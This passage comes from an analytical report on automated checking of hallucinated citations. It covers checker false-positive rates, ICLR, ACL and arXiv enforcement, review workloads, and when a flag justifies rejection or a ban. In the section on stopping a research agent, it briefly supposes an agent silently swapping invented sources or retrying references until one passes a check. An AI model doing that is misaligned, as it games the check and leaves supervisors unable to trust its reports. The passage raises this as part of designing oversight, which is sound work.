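Even if the published rates held, the system would raise about 561 flags on those 10,000 references, of which 198 (35%) would be correct. That precision is much better than the 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone, but almost two-thirds of the flags would still be false alarms.

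The system is cheap to run. Kim and colleagues estimate that Sonnet 4.6 with access to bibtex-updater costs $13.25 per 1,000 references, while bibtex-updater alone costs almost nothing. If only a fifth of the references go to the model, as in the test, checking a report with 50 references would cost about 14 cents, compared with 66 cents if they all did.

### A version for student dissertations

In October 2026, Ali and Elawady proposed a simpler sequence that an examiner can run in an ordinary chatbot. The examiner first tells the chatbot to search for each reference and answer "exists", with a link, or "not found". The examiner then tells it to compare each reference's authors, year, venue, volume and pages with the record, to give a reason for any mismatch, and not to judge the paper's content. Finally, the examiner checks whether the sources support a sample of the most important claims.

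Ali and Elawady tried the first two stages on 100 citations from student dissertations, after planting ten nonexistent works and ten references with wrong details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten nonexistent works, while Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine and missed one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Claude also found "several" of the references with wrong details, but Ali and Elawady give no exact number.

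The chatbots' score of ten out of ten comes from a small sample and is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70%. A larger problem is that Ali and Elawady report no false positive rate. The chatbots would have had the same scores if they had also flagged half of the 80 genuine citations. Ali and Elawady recommend manually reviewing every flag, because indexes have gaps and unusual formatting can cause false alarms.

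They call the method "zero-cost" because it needs no specialised software and works in free chatbots. But it still takes the examiner's time, and nobody can estimate how much without a false positive rate.

### ICLR's 9,000 flags

ICLR used a similar sequence on a much larger scale. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes a system that extracted references from submissions and searched for them in several databases and on the web. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, reviewed the flags first. The programme chairs, who run the selection process, then checked every flagged reference themselves. At least three people reviewed each affected paper. ICLR desk-rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references, turning them down without completing peer review, and let authors appeal.

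ICLR had already announced that it would treat hallucinated references as a violation of its Code of Ethics. It desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions, but that number covers every kind of violation. The chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill (2026, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*) how many of the rejections were for hallucinated references. ICLR's account also doesn't give how many appeals there were or how many succeeded.

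According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. The flagged citations appeared in around 1,000 manuscripts, about 5% of submissions.

ICLR acknowledged that its system had "a significant false positive rate", but it probably meant that many of the flags were wrong (low precision). It gave the example of a reference whose title the authors had translated into English. If GPTZero's figures describe the same system, it flagged only 1.3% of all citations, so its false positive rate cannot have been much higher than that.

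That 1.3% is also hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' test, in which GPTZero's tool wrongly flagged 47% of correct references from real manuscripts. GPTZero may have used stricter settings for ICLR or passed on only the most serious flags. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's claim that the tool was more than 99% accurate. At 99% accuracy, it would still make 7,000 mistakes in 700,000 citations.

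If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, checking 9,000 flags once would take 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks. Having three people check each flag would take 2,250 hours in total. Five minutes is a guess, but the *GhostCite* researchers took about a month to review 2,530 flagged citations, and at that pace 9,000 would take three and a half months.

The workload would have been much greater with the false positive rates from HALLMARK. The following estimates treat nearly all of the 700,000 citations as correct and again allow five minutes per flag:

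| Checker | False positive rate | False alarms | Hours to dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 26,000 | 2,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 35,000 | 2,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 108,000 | 9,000 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with optional use of bibtex-updater | 43.1% | 302,000 | 25,000 |

At Kim and colleagues' prices, the last option would cost about $9,300 to run, a small sum next to 25,000 hours of work.

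The penalty also affects how much a reviewer has to check. If one fabricated reference is enough for rejection, the reviewer can stop at the first confirmed case, so a manuscript with nine flags may need only one check. To clear the manuscript or ask for a full correction, the reviewer has to check all nine.

### ACL's accepted papers

ACL screened papers later, after accepting them. Its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References* reports that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference cited literature that did not exist. Reviewers had caught other such papers earlier. An automated system flagged possible problems in the final versions, and programme chairs and senior area chairs confirmed that the cited works did not exist. ACL then rejected the papers, although it recognised that some authors might already have made travel plans.

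ACL stressed that it did not matter whether a person or a language model had invented a reference. This simplifies the decision, because human experts can establish that a work does not exist much more easily than who or what made it up.

The statement does not mention appeals or how many flags the experts dismissed. In a later update, ACL said affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so a paper that had already passed peer review has to start over because of its references. Earlier screening would have avoided some of this waste. ACL used the automated system only once the papers no longer had to be anonymous, which suggests it was reluctant to use such software on anonymous submissions.

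### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's penalty applies to authors as well as papers. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a language model's output. His examples, as 404 Media reported, included hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the model, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept an author's papers before arXiv did.

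Tay notes that Dietterich announced this on the social network X, not a formal arXiv page. The news site TechSpot reported that moderators must verify the evidence before any penalty and that authors can appeal before a ban becomes final.

By July the rules sounded more flexible. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. The peer-review requirement applies in "a number of cases" and typically ends after three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad paper.

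These exceptions protect people who did nothing wrong, but they also give staff and volunteer moderators more cases to investigate. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argued in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that judging every case and appeal would be onerous. But if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, he added, other authors have little reason to check their references.

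Submissions to arXiv have continued to grow. In October, Gault (2026) reported that arXiv was limiting them because they had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. Each author may now submit at most two new papers a month. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

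If arXiv screened all of these papers and had as many flags per paper as ICLR, it would have about 19,000 flags a month. At five minutes each, checking them once would take 1,600 hours, the full-time work of about ten people. arXiv would also have to replace the checks regularly. Sigurðsson said such tools have a short useful life because AI systems change and users adapt.

### What a wrong flag costs

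A flag that is accurate enough to justify a second look may not be accurate enough to justify a punishment. Let q be the chance that a flag is right, M the harm prevented by acting on a correct flag, and W the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm if qM is greater than (1 − q)W, which means that

q > W ÷ (W + M).

Suppose that a false reference wastes one hour of readers' time, so M is one hour. With invented values for W, the three main uses of a flag need very different levels of accuracy:

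| Response to the flag | Harm if the flag is wrong | Flag must be right at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the author or agent to check the reference | 5 minutes | 8% of the time |
| Stop the research agent | 4 hours | 80% of the time |
| Ban the author for a year | 1,000 hours | 99.9% of the time |

A ban may also deter other authors, which would make M larger. But even if each justified ban saved 100 hours, flags would need to be right 91% of the time. The two-stage system's estimated precision of 35% is enough only for the first use.

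When the checks are used to prompt corrections, a wrong flag does little harm because the author can reply with a link to the work. A checker with a high detection rate is therefore preferable, even if it raises many false alarms. Kim and colleagues recommend such checkers for authors checking their own work before submission.

**Stopping a research agent.** An agent's report can contain dozens of references, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. If a checker wrongly flags 3.7% of correct references and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 correct references is

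1 − (1 − 0.037)⁵⁰ = 85%.

The checker would therefore block most flawless reports. To block fewer than 5% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. False alarms probably cluster, as ICLR's flags did, so it would block fewer of these reports than this calculation suggests.

A better policy is to hold back the doubtful reference and any claim that depends on it while the agent continues with other work. Academic search tools already do something similar. Tay explains that when a citation label does not match a retrieved record, the software has the model write the answer again. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis likewise favours changing how documents are written so that false references are harder to add and correct ones easier to verify.

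The software should also log the original reference. If the agent silently replaces an invented source, the supervisor cannot tell from the final report that the agent ever invented one. The supervisor should also limit the number of attempts, so that the agent cannot keep trying references until one passes.

Punishing an author harms a named person and is hard to reverse, so it is dangerous to rely on flags alone. For Naddaf and Quill's analysis in *Nature*, a company called Grounded AI used its tool to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that the suspicious references in 22 were genuine, and could not settle the other 13. Punishing authors automatically for all 100 publications would have meant at least 22 wrongful accusations, even though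 the tool had ranked them as the most suspicious.

### Automatic rejection or human review?

The best argument for automatic rejection is that authors can check their own references with far less effort than a conference can. A free tool such as CheckIfExist looks up a reference in seconds. If organisers have to investigate every case, volunteers end up doing the checking that careless authors skipped. A rule that applies to every submission would also avoid the selective enforcement that worries Richardson.

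Dietterich goes further, arguing that if authors clearly did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper." This view has some support. GPTZero told Goldman that about half of the 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers in which it found hallucinated citations were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that such citations more often than not reflect broader problems with a paper.

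The NeurIPS board pointed out that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may only have asked a language model to format a citation. Springer Nature has corrected papers instead of retracting them when authors could show that the rest of the paper was reliable and that the error came from, for example, a translation tool. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental journal that corrected a garbled reference to a real preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions.

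Human reviewers can consider these explanations and recognise a translated title or an obscure journal. They can also consider how much the reference matters. Mohammad Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik have proposed treating nonexistent references as research misconduct when they serve as the data for a paper's findings, as in a literature review. In most other papers, an invented reference in the introduction does less damage.

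On current evidence, human review is necessary for rejections and bans. ICLR and ACL had people confirm the flags, and arXiv's moderators have to verify the evidence. Automatic rejection could become reasonable for a few kinds of fault that need no interpretation, such as an arXiv number whose month is given as 13, but even that could be a typing error in a reference to a real paper.

Automation is easier to justify when a paper is first submitted. The system could return the manuscript with a list of doubtful references and let the authors correct each one or supply a link. Authors could resolve most false alarms this way in a few minutes, without involving the organisers. Reviewers would have to examine only the references that the authors insist are real and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because authors could fabricate a link or replace an invented source with an irrelevant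 one.
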